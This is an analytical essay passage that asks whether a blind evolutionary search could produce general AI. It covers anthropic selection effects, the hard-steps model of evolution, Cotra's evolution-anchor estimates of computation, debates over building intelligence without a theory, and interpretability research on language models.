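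Odds of 1 to 1 here mean only that your opinion hasn't changed. Someone who began by thinking the hard hypothesis was a thousand times as likely as the alternative would still think so. The result also depends on the universe being large. With only a million suitable planets, the hard hypothesis would probably mean no civilisations at all, so the existence of even one would count heavily against it.

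SIA therefore gives the evolutionary argument very strong support, perhaps too strong. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, even if all other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. It seems odd to be so certain about biology with almost no biological evidence. SIA also makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like you, if you initially gave this any chance above zero.

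But SSA has strange results too. If the reference class includes all past and future humans, the fact that we are among the first 100 billion or so is evidence that there will never be many trillions. This is called the Doomsday Argument, and several philosophers have adopted SIA to avoid it.

Even SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence arose quickly on almost every planet, few people would find themselves in the first civilisation on a planet 4.5 billion years old, and visitors from elsewhere might have settled Earth before humans appeared. So SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving somewhat less than once per solar system, but not with its being extraordinarily rare.

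### Intelligence in other animals

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved once, in our own ancestors. It doesn't guarantee that anything similar evolved in other animals, so separate origins of intelligence are the same kind of evidence as separate origins of sonar. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

Octopuses are the best example. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. For their size, octopuses have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl several times, returning to its den in between, then wrapped its arms around the bowl and pulled out the cork.

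Crows, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which are much more closely related to us, may be about as intelligent as the non-human great apes. According to Patton in *Scientific American Mind*, complex brains evolved separately in molluscs, in bony fishes, in sharks and their relatives, and in reptiles and birds.

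These brains are not all alike. Moravec notes that some kinds of learning depend on the cortex in mammals but on other regions in birds. According to the research group AI Impacts, if birds and primates perform about equally well with differently organised brains, then more than one design works. It might even mean that workable designs are fairly easy to find, given enough neurons. A blind search would then be more likely to find one.

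The animal evidence makes it unlikely that evolving a crow's intelligence from a simple nervous system required extraordinary luck. But the luck could have come earlier, because all these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor. An ancestor can contribute a lot without anyone noticing. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Perhaps that ancestor also had some rare feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend.

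Evolution could also have been lucky later, since no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. A crow's intelligence might be like a chess program's ability, impressive but hard to extend to other tasks. But the lack of a second human-level species is weak evidence that reaching that level is hard, because the first species to get there may take over the niche and prevent others from following, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

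The effect of luck on the search would depend on when in evolution it occurred. If the rare event was the early design of nerve cells, programmers could perhaps start the search with artificial neural networks, provided those networks copy whatever made real nerve cells so useful. But if the rare event happened between apes and humans, the search would have to repeat it, because nobody knows what to copy.

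### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of humans' appearance as evidence of how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Carter, who used a longer estimate of the time remaining, argued that there was no reason to expect the typical time to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, civilisations would usually appear early in a planet's life, and ours did not. So it was probably much longer, which means that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. The few civilisations that do appear must do so before their planets become uninhabitable, and will often appear late in that period.

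On this view, evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose a step takes an average of μ years, much longer than the habitable period T. The chance that it has happened by time t is then about t/μ. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about:

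t^n / (n! × μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ)

We find the timing on planets where evolution succeeds by dividing this by the same expression with T in place of t. Everything except the times cancels, leaving (t/T)^n.

The timing therefore depends on how many hard steps there were, but not on how hard they were. With a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, five steps that take 50 billion years each on average would all be completed on about one planet in seven million. If they took 500 billion years each, that would fall to about one planet in 700 billion. Civilisations would appear at the same times on the successful planets in both cases.

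Robin Hanson compares this to picking five locks within an hour by trial and error. Three of the locks take one, ten and 100 hours to pick on average, but in the rare successful attempts all three take similar times, usually a fraction of an hour each. Someone who hears only about the successes can't tell which of the three was hardest.

The number of steps affects how much habitable time is left when intelligence appears. On Earth, about 1.1 billion years are left, assuming a habitable period of 5.5 billion years.

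| Number of hard steps | Average time left on successful planets | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 51% |
| 5 | 0.9 billion years | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 20 | 0.26 billion years | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman concludes that there were probably no more than seven hard steps. In *How hard is artificial intelligence?*, an online discussion of his paper with Bostrom, a reader asked why this makes intelligence seem easier to produce. The reply was that one might have expected the human brain to depend on hundreds of improbable innovations, but the timing rules out nearly all such possibilities. AI designers would therefore have fewer improbable inventions to reproduce.

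The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. Even if there were seven hard steps and the last came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, the model gives less than a 1% chance that another also came after the split. But the timing can't show that this last step was easy. The evidence from octopuses and crows can't show that either, because no animal outside our lineage has taken the step.

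Another participant in the discussion objected that the model ignores mass extinctions, which can undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the model could therefore underestimate the number of hard steps, but they think the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe. They also concede that the model can't detect dead ends. If most planets quickly evolved a kind of nervous system that could never support high intelligence, and the animals that had it prevented a better kind from evolving, intelligence would be rare, but the planets where it did evolve would show no unusual delay. Dead ends may matter less to a search on a computer, because a program could restart the search whenever it stalled, though each restart would use more computation.

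### Evolution without hard steps

Carter's reasoning assumes that if intelligence were easy to evolve, nothing would have delayed it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that Earth itself caused a long delay. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere had almost no oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level to live in a place permanently, and Earth apparently didn't reach this reliably until about 400 million years ago. Fires in the open air need about 88%. Humans may have appeared late simply because they couldn't have lived on Earth much earlier.

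The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These events are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, as one would expect of hard steps. Each also seems to have happened only once, which many biologists take as a sign that such events are improbable.

However, Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why an event might seem unique, one of which is that the evidence of other cases may have disappeared. The ancestor of algae and plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and for a long time this seemed to have happened only once. Then biologists found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had absorbed a different bacterium within the past 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known.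 If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would have realised that this had happened twice.

The first success can also prevent a second. Early oxygen-producing bacteria may have outcompeted any rivals before they could fully develop. The oxygen these bacteria released also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily begin again.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to be likely on planets such as Earth. If that rise was unlikely, the lucky event was geological rather than biological. Telescopes may eventually help settle this, because the alternative implies that oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

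If they are right, the delay is mostly irrelevant to a computer search, which doesn't have to wait for oxygen, and so it is poor evidence against the third premise. Carter's formula can also be applied to the shorter period in which people could live on Earth. That period began about 400 million years ago and may last another billion, so humans appeared after less than a third of it. If one hard step had to happen in that period, the chance of finishing so early would be about 29%. With two hard steps it would be about 8%, and with three about 2%. This is modest evidence that evolution needed few hard steps, if any, in the period when the brain gained most of its complexity.

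### How far to adjust a forecast

Shulman and Bostrom defend the evolutionary argument with qualifications. The draft abstract quoted in the online discussion described it as "largely intact". In the published version, they conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument little or not at all under SIA and perhaps moderately under SSA, and that the argument faces other challenges, including the amount of computation evolution used.

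The two problems multiply because an estimate of that computation normally covers the history of only one planet. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, a search that copies it would need about a million times as much computation on average. The factor is two on the easy hypothesis in the earlier example and 10^12 on the hard one.

However, the search may not have to repeat every hard step. Suppose there were five, each taking an average of 50 billion years, and four came before the first nervous systems. Programmers can skip those four, since a computer doesn't need cells or photosynthesis. The remaining step would take 50 billion years on average, about 80 times as long as evolution took to get from the worm-like ancestor to humans. So the forecaster should multiply the computation used since that ancestor by about 80, not by several million. If the remaining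 step took 50 trillion years on average, the factor would be about 80,000, but the timing of events on Earth would be the same.

An average factor can be misleading when uncertainty is this large. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that no hard step remains after the first nervous systems, and a 10% chance of one that multiplies the search by 10^12. The average factor is about 10^11, which makes the search seem hopeless, even though the forecaster thinks one repetition of evolution from that point would probably succeed. The chance that a given amount of search would be enough is more informative, and here it is about 90% for one repetition.

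## How much computation blind search would need

A blind search on the scale of evolution would have to run an enormous number of artificial brains and keep the best. Researchers estimate how much computation this would take by adding up what animal brains performed while human intelligence evolved. The best-known estimate is about 200 trillion times the computation used in the largest known AI training run, so the scenario depends heavily on whether a search could succeed with less.

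### Adding up the brains

The computation needed is the product of four numbers: the animals with nervous systems alive at one time, the neurons in each, the operations a computer needs to imitate one neuron for a second, and the seconds evolution took after the first neurons appeared. The estimate leaves out the earlier stages of evolution because programmers can skip them.

Shulman and Bostrom begin with 10^19 insects and give each 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. That makes 10^24 neurons, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand each. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second, so simulating all these neurons for a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

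The operations per neuron affect this total most. A realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, and a more detailed one takes thousands of times more again. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units might need only one to ten per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give their range as the speed of a computer that could finish in a year, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, and Bostrom repeated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Over the whole year, that is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (The lower end seems too low, since the smallest inputs they list multiply to 10^34 FLOP per second, not 10^31.)

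Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the world, bases her estimate of evolution's computation on nematodes instead. These tiny worms are so numerous that their brains together perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10^15 each, perform nearly as much, but for most of human history there were far fewer people. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as roughly a nematode and gets a total of 10^41 FLOP, which she calls the "evolution anchor".

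| | Shulman and Bostrom, with simple neurons | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at one time | 10^19 insects, then ten times the neurons to include other animals | 10^21 |
| Neurons per animal | 100,000 | About 300 |
| FLOP per neuron per second | 1,000 | About 33 |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 |

(Cotra estimates 10,000 FLOP per second for a whole worm. The neuron count is that of *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode.)

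Cotra's estimate depends most on population size, and most of those worms were not our ancestors. If the search needed only a lineage of ten billion animals with brains like a mouse's, at about 10^12 FLOP per second each, the total would be 10^38 FLOP, a thousandth of her estimate. But other animals mattered to our ancestors as food, predators, parasites and competitors, so it isn't clear that a search could leave them out.

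Cotra doubts that her evolution anchor is the right guide to how much computation AI will need, and gives it only 10% of the weight in her forecast (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*). The anchor assumes that human designs save very little computation compared with natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. Though strange for AI companies, this assumption is reasonable for a blind search with nobody to improve it.

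### The distance from today's largest runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. (Companies rarely publish such figures, so a newer model may have used more.) Cotra's total, 10^41 FLOP, is 2 × 10^14 times as large. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs every month. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that site would need nearly two trillion years to reach Cotra's total.

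Exponential growth in computation would greatly shorten the wait. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, compared with about 98 years if growth were 1.4-fold a year.

### How much of the growth comes from better chips

The slower rate is roughly what better hardware alone provides. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper, ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which is 1.4-fold a year. AI companies have increased their training compute faster than that by using more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. On a logarithmic scale, a third of fivefold annual growth is 1.7-fold a year, which leaves about 2.1-fold for more chips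 (1.4 × 1.7 × 2.1 is about 5). This division is rough because the figures cover different years.

Neither longer training runs nor higher spending could keep adding growth for 20 years. A three-month run that became 1.7 times longer every year would take more than 10,000 years by the end of that period. Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year, and Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If that run cost $500 million and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, a run of 10^41 FLOP 20 years from now would still cost about $10^20, around a million times the world economy's current annual output.

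A self-improving hardware cycle could supply better chips, but not investors' money, so 98 years is the more relevant figure. If the cycle improved chips four times as fast, the wait would fall to about 24 years. It could also shorten the wait by adding chips without anyone paying for them, but only if it built and ran its own factories.

However, current chip technology would reach its physical limits long before then. Even at 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, roughly the best that CMOS circuits may allow, 10^41 operations would use as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about 90 years. At a million times the H100's efficiency, which Forethought considers possible, they would use about a week's worth. The search would therefore need either a new kind of hardware or far fewer operations.

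More efficient software might reduce the total. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, reports that AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, whereas she had expected about 30%. It puts growth in computation itself at 3.6-fold a year, lower than Epoch AI's fivefold. Together, the threefold and 3.6-fold gains would close the gap in about 14 years. But the software gains come from training neural networks by gradient descent, and they may not help a search that works by mutation and selection.

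### Why the total may be too high

Shulman and Bostrom think a programmer could avoid much of evolution's waste, because natural selection was not a search for intelligence. A cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring if its brain uses too much food or takes too long to mature. If most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Natural selection must often have eliminated brains that a search for intelligence would have kept.

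Much selection also acted on traits other than intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites kept evolving in response to each other. And evolution has no record of its failures, so the same fatal mutations keep appearing.

The totals also include every second of an animal's life, but a program might need only a short test. Thompson's search scored each circuit in about five seconds. If an animal lives for a year and a test takes 1,000 simulated seconds, the test uses about 30,000 times less computation than simulating the animal's whole life.

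This saving may not apply to general intelligence, because a 17-minute test can't show whether a program learns well over several years. Cotra uses the term "effective horizon" for roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved a system. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible for the AI she has in mind, and says this is her biggest source of uncertainty.

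Shulman and Bostrom say the total savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing. These savings would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. AutoML-Zero used more than 10^16 FLOP to find a simple image classifier, so the largest saving is unrealistic, but the two smaller ones are harder to rule out.

### What a simulated world would cost

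Both estimates include only the computation for brains. A computer would also have to simulate the physical world in which evolution took place. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of how much computation this would take, and they vary widely.

The lowest estimates for simulating an environment come from a critique by Nuño Sempere. Running the computer game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an existing simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But one copy of Minecraft couldn't be the environment for 10^21 worms, so these figures are probably far too low for a world as crowded as Cotra's.

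If the search used as much computation to simulate the world as to simulate the brains, each square metre of Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. A square ten metres across would then have roughly the power of a graphics card, enough for a detailed video game but not for realistic chemistry. If simulating each worm's surroundings instead took 10^11 FLOP per second, the world would take 10^48 FLOP, ten million times as much as the brains.

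The highest estimate, 10^60 FLOP, comes from a blogger who imagined simulating atoms. The blogger assumed one operation per second for each atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom per second is almost certainly too few. But most of those atoms surely had nothing to do with intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. Programs already learn from simple games and mathematical proofs, environments that take very little computation to simulate. A world designed to reward reasoning might therefore need less computation than a copy of Earth and be more effective. But somebody would have to design that world without knowing which features of Earth were necessary for general intelligence. In the Kempner study, even the shape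 of the land affected which behaviour evolved.

Ege Erdil, a critic of Cotra's estimate, starts from energy instead of counting neurons. He takes the energy Earth receives each year and calculates how many operations it could power at Landauer's bound. He then makes large deductions, because real systems are far less efficient and most of the energy did nothing for evolution. This gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical bound with the efficiency of the human body and get at most 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's total. Their result mildly supports her figure as an estimate of the computation animals' brains did. But, as they point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so their figure is not an upper limit on the computation needed to repeat evolution.

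None of these totals accounts for luck. Erdil thinks accounting for it would add at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10^47.

Jennifer Lin, another critic, points out that the search has to cover the right kinds of brain. Animal brains have complicated feedback connections and change their structure during life, and nobody knows how to define a set of designs as broad as the one evolution explored. A search could use 10^41 FLOP on a narrower set and find nothing, just as the Kempner study's agents could never have evolved memory.

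The table shows how much these assumptions matter if growth somehow continued at each rate.

| Total FLOP | What it assumes | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 1.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | A search ten billion times as efficient as evolution | 6 | 29 |
| 10^36 | A search 100,000 times as efficient | 13 | 64 |
| 10^41 | Cotra's estimate | 20 | 98 |
| 10^47 | The same, with a millionfold allowance for luck | 29 | 139 |
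| 10^60 | A simulation of atoms | 48 | 228 |

### Whether a cheaper evolution would still work

The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects to calling evolution brute force because it is hard to know in advance which parts of it were waste. He accepts that evolution was very inefficient and that people will eventually manage with much less computation. But evolution used design ideas stored in genomes, depended on the structure of ecosystems, and varied organisms in many ways at once. Copying all of this takes an enormous amount of computation, and simplifying it may remove the kinds of variation that led to intelligence.

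Fruit flies show what a stored design idea can do. Mutations affecting a single control gene can give a fly a second pair of wings, because its genome already contains reusable instructions for building them. (Shulman and Bostrom mention a related argument by the computer scientist Eric Baum, that the organisation of the genome was itself an advance relevant to AI. If so, starting the count at the first neurons leaves out some of the work.)

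Parts of an ecosystem that seem irrelevant to intelligence may similarly help produce it. Parasites in Tierra caused their hosts to evolve defences, so simulating the contest between parasites and immune systems may be useful even when the goal is intelligence. A programmer who removed predators to save computation might also remove the main selection pressure for good eyesight or planning.

Benson-Tilsen's critics reply that evolution produced minds without a theory of intelligence and under biological constraints that programmers don't face. They see language models as evidence that other methods can overcome at least some of the obstacles using existing computers. If one method stalls, people can try another, and only one has to work.

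The reply makes a reasonable case that people could build general intelligence without a full theory of it. But it relies on people to notice when a method has stalled and choose the next one, so it gives little support to the idea that a blind search could succeed alone. The critics also don't claim that large evolutionary simulations will be practical soon. Benson-Tilsen's objection doesn't prove that a search using less computation would fail, but it does mean that the efficient rows of the table are guesses, because nobody has shown which parts of evolution a search can safely leave out.

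### What language models do to the estimate

Today's AI models can write programs, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject after training that takes about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Whether or not they have general intelligence, they are strong evidence that people can get much of the way to that with a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP.

Another of Cotra's anchors, the "lifetime anchor", comes much closer to these totals. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second uses 10^24 FLOP in about 32 years. In 2020 Cotra doubted that this anchor was a good guide, partly because AI systems needed far more experience than people. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore set the middle of the lifetime estimate about a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about half that.

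But evolution has already shaped a child's brain, and a language model learns from text that contains the explanations, proofs and arguments of people with such brains. So the 10^24 FLOP for the child leaves out the computation needed to evolve a brain that can learn so quickly, and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the model leaves out the computation needed to produce the people who wrote the text. People also designed the model's architecture and training method. A blind search without any of this would have to find programs that had some reason to invent language before any of them could learn from what others had written.

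Human examples aren't always necessary. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person by playing against itself, with no human games to study. But simulating Go takes very little computation, the game has an exact score, and AlphaGo Zero used gradient descent and a method of looking ahead that people had designed. Its success without human data in one narrow field therefore doesn't show that a machine can do without human guidance in every field.

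So language models greatly reduce the computation probably needed to build general intelligence, but they barely change the estimate for finding it blindly. This makes the scenario's conditions harder to meet, because both methods can use the same computers. Suppose guided training needs 10^28 FLOP and blind search needs 10^36, which is 100,000 times less than Cotra's total. If available computation grew fivefold a year, there would be enough for guided training in about two years and for blind search in about 13. If it grew 1.4-fold a year, guided training would take about nine years and blind search about 64.

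## Whether intelligence can be built before it is understood

The fourth premise is that the search finds general intelligence before people understand how it works. That is possible only if someone or something can build general intelligence without a theory of it. Engineers have often built things they couldn't explain, but they usually understood part of what they were doing.

### Steam engines and atomic bombs

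In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of a mine. In 1824, more than a century later, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. In the meantime, engineers improved their engines by testing them. Around 1770 John Smeaton changed the dimensions of a small engine one at a time and measured the effects, then built engines that did roughly twice as much work per ton of coal.

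But Newcomen's engine depended on fairly recent physics. Evangelista Torricelli had argued in the 1640s that the atmosphere has weight. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out of two joined metal hemispheres and showed that teams of horses couldn't pull them apart. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. Still, a well-read person of his time could have explained what pushed the piston, though nobody could explain why the engine wasted about 99% of the energy in its coal.

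Physicists explained nuclear fission in early 1939, before they produced a chain reaction in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in 1945. Trial and error would have been hopeless, because a piece of uranium slightly below the necessary size doesn't explode at all. By contrast, an engine that wastes 99% of its energy still pumps water, so its owner can tell whether a change has improved it.

People can therefore build a device before they understand it if poor versions already work a little. Partial success is also what made the switch puzzle solvable in 450 flips instead of 10^30 guesses. Much of the disagreement about the fourth premise is over whether general intelligence is more like the engine, which worked a little even in poor versions, or the bomb, which did not.

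### The case for building without a theory

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that understanding intelligence might help in practice but isn't necessary for building it. They give two examples in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, and gradient descent has produced the recent advances in AI without requiring its users to understand intelligence.

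Natural selection produced intelligence without a theory of it, so a theory isn't necessary in principle. But evolution may have needed 10^41 operations and a lot of luck, so its success doesn't show that people can do without a theory in practice. Gradient descent is practical and has brought the field this far without much understanding, but the rest of the way might require an idea that nobody will find by training larger models.

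Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten built-in human knowledge by a large margin. This is a reason to expect that intelligence can be built before it is understood. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers often work as if their computers will never get faster, in which case building in what they know about chess or speech would be one of the few ways to improve a program. If the computation a given sum buys grows 1.4-fold a year, waiting seven years gains at least as much as adding human knowledge that makes a program ten times as efficient. After 20 years, the same money buys about 800 times as much computation.

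*Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, lists the fields where this has happened: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Matuschak adds that researchers find the lesson unappealing because getting results from their own understanding of a problem is satisfying.

Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them. His argument is good evidence that people can build a system without understanding the field it works in. It is weaker evidence that they can build one without understanding learning, because people had to invent those general methods and notice which ones kept improving with more computation. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, also combined its enormous search with rules that experts had helped tune for judging positions.

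Language models only partly fit the lesson. They use a general method and a great deal of computation, but they also learn from an enormous amount of human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were the right route, because they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the theory has to come first. He accepts that general intelligence on a computer is possible, because the laws of physics allow a computer to imitate any physical process, including those in a brain. His 2012 essay *Creative blocks* argues that the ability that sets human brains apart can't be specified the way a program's other abilities can. Deutsch (2019) identifies this ability as thinking, by which he means creating explanatory knowledge, and says AI researchers should be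 looking for it.

To write an ordinary program, a programmer states what outputs it should produce and then tests whether it produces them. But nobody can state a new explanation in advance, because anyone who could would already have it. In 1900, no programmer could have listed the correct outputs for a program that would invent general relativity. Deutsch concludes that a programmer would have to know how minds create explanations and write a program that works that way. He compares trying to write such a program without this knowledge to hoping that skyscrapers will fly if built tall enough.

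On this view, good results from today's AI systems are weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence co-sponsored a talk by Deutsch, and its list of the points discussed includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, Deutsch thought in 2012 that six decades of research had achieved virtually nothing towards artificial general intelligence.

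Natural selection is a problem for Deutsch's objection because it produced creatures that can explain things without a prior specification of how to do so. His objection applies most directly to people who try to write the program, and a blind search doesn't need anyone to write that program. But the people running the search still have to choose what to reward, and they can't reward the right explanation if they don't know it.

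A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks* replied that creativity must be some form of search, because there is no other way to reach a new solution. Deutsch could accept much of this, since he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. But even if creativity is a form of search, a search through programs might never find one that can guess and criticise as people do.

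Mathematics is a better counterexample, because a program can check a proof that no person has thought of. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades. So people can test for at least some new knowledge without already having it.

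Deutsch might answer that people had stated the conjecture, and that a proof can be correct without explaining much. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he also argues that no test of behaviour can settle whether a program thinks, since an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge in its answers came from the programmer. This is a reasonable worry about a model trained on much of the internet. But it makes his view hard to disprove, because a sceptic can always credit a model's next achievement to its training data.

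### What LeCun and Marcus doubt

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt, more narrowly, whether present methods can reach general intelligence. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different kind of system, which would plan by using a world model to predict what would happen after each possible action. LeCun thinks a program trained only to predict text learns too little about the physical world to do this well.

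Marcus argues in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks do badly on problems that differ from their training examples. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and variables that older AI programs used.

If either LeCun or Marcus is right, the field needs at least one more important idea, but it might not need a theory of general intelligence. LeCun's world model would also be a neural network that learns by gradient descent, so its builders still wouldn't choose or necessarily understand what happens inside it. Marcus's approach requires people to design more of the system, so his view is a little closer to Deutsch's.

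### What people had to know to make language models

Language models are the hardest case to classify, because people supplied much of what goes into them but no explanation of how they work. Developers choose the training text, the loss and the architecture (usually a transformer, a kind of neural network), and gradient descent sets the weights.

In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a text over and over. If it gave the word that actually came next a probability p, the loss for that word is −ln p. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 words has a loss of 10.8. If it gives the right word one chance in 100, the loss is 4.6, and if it gives it an even chance, the loss is 0.7. (Models actually predict tokens, which can be words or parts of words.)

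This score rewards partial success. A model's score improves a little when it learns that a noun often follows "the", more when it learns grammar, and more again when it can follow a proof well enough to predict the next line. The Avida researchers had to choose eight easier functions that could lead to "equals", but ordinary text contains steps of many sizes without anyone listing them. So a large part of general intelligence, like the steam engine and unlike the bomb, seems possible to build before it is understood.

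The steps are in the training text because people wrote them there, but those people didn't know how their brains had produced the books and proofs they wrote. A model can therefore learn from the results of human thought before anyone can explain how people think. Training text counts as human help, which matters for the third premise, but not as the understanding of intelligence that the fourth premise is about.

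A defender of the scenario could borrow this idea by having people leave a library behind along with the search program. The program could then use mutation and selection to look for programs that predict the library's contents. That would give a blind search some of the intermediate steps it lacks. But each test would still return one score instead of a billion slopes, so the search would probably need vastly more computation than gradient descent on the same library.

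The developers' knowledge is rather like Newcomen's. They know what drives the process, can measure whether a change helps, and can predict fairly well how far the loss will fall if they use more computation. But they have no theory of what general intelligence requires or how close their present methods are to it.

### How much researchers can explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out what gradient descent has built after training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, one of the field's most ambitious recent papers, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked in language models for something like the global workspace described in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace,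 where all these processes can use it.

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, h, and updates the list in one layer after another. The final list determines which token comes next. To interpret the list at an earlier layer ℓ, the researchers measured how small changes to it affect the final list, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

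J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a list from layer ℓ by J_ℓ estimates the list's typical effect on the end of the process. The model's last step converts that estimate into scores for words, which rank the words that the list tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this ranking the Jacobian lens.

The averaging matters because a pattern's effect can vary between prompts. Suppose one pattern in the list makes the word "France" more likely in nearly every prompt, while another makes it more likely in some prompts and less likely in others. The first has a large average effect and the second almost none, so only the first appears to represent France in a form the model can generally put into words.

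The lens often finds words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its sequence.

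These patterns also affect what the model does. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in this way, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked all such patterns, Claude still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but it did much worse at complicated reasoning.

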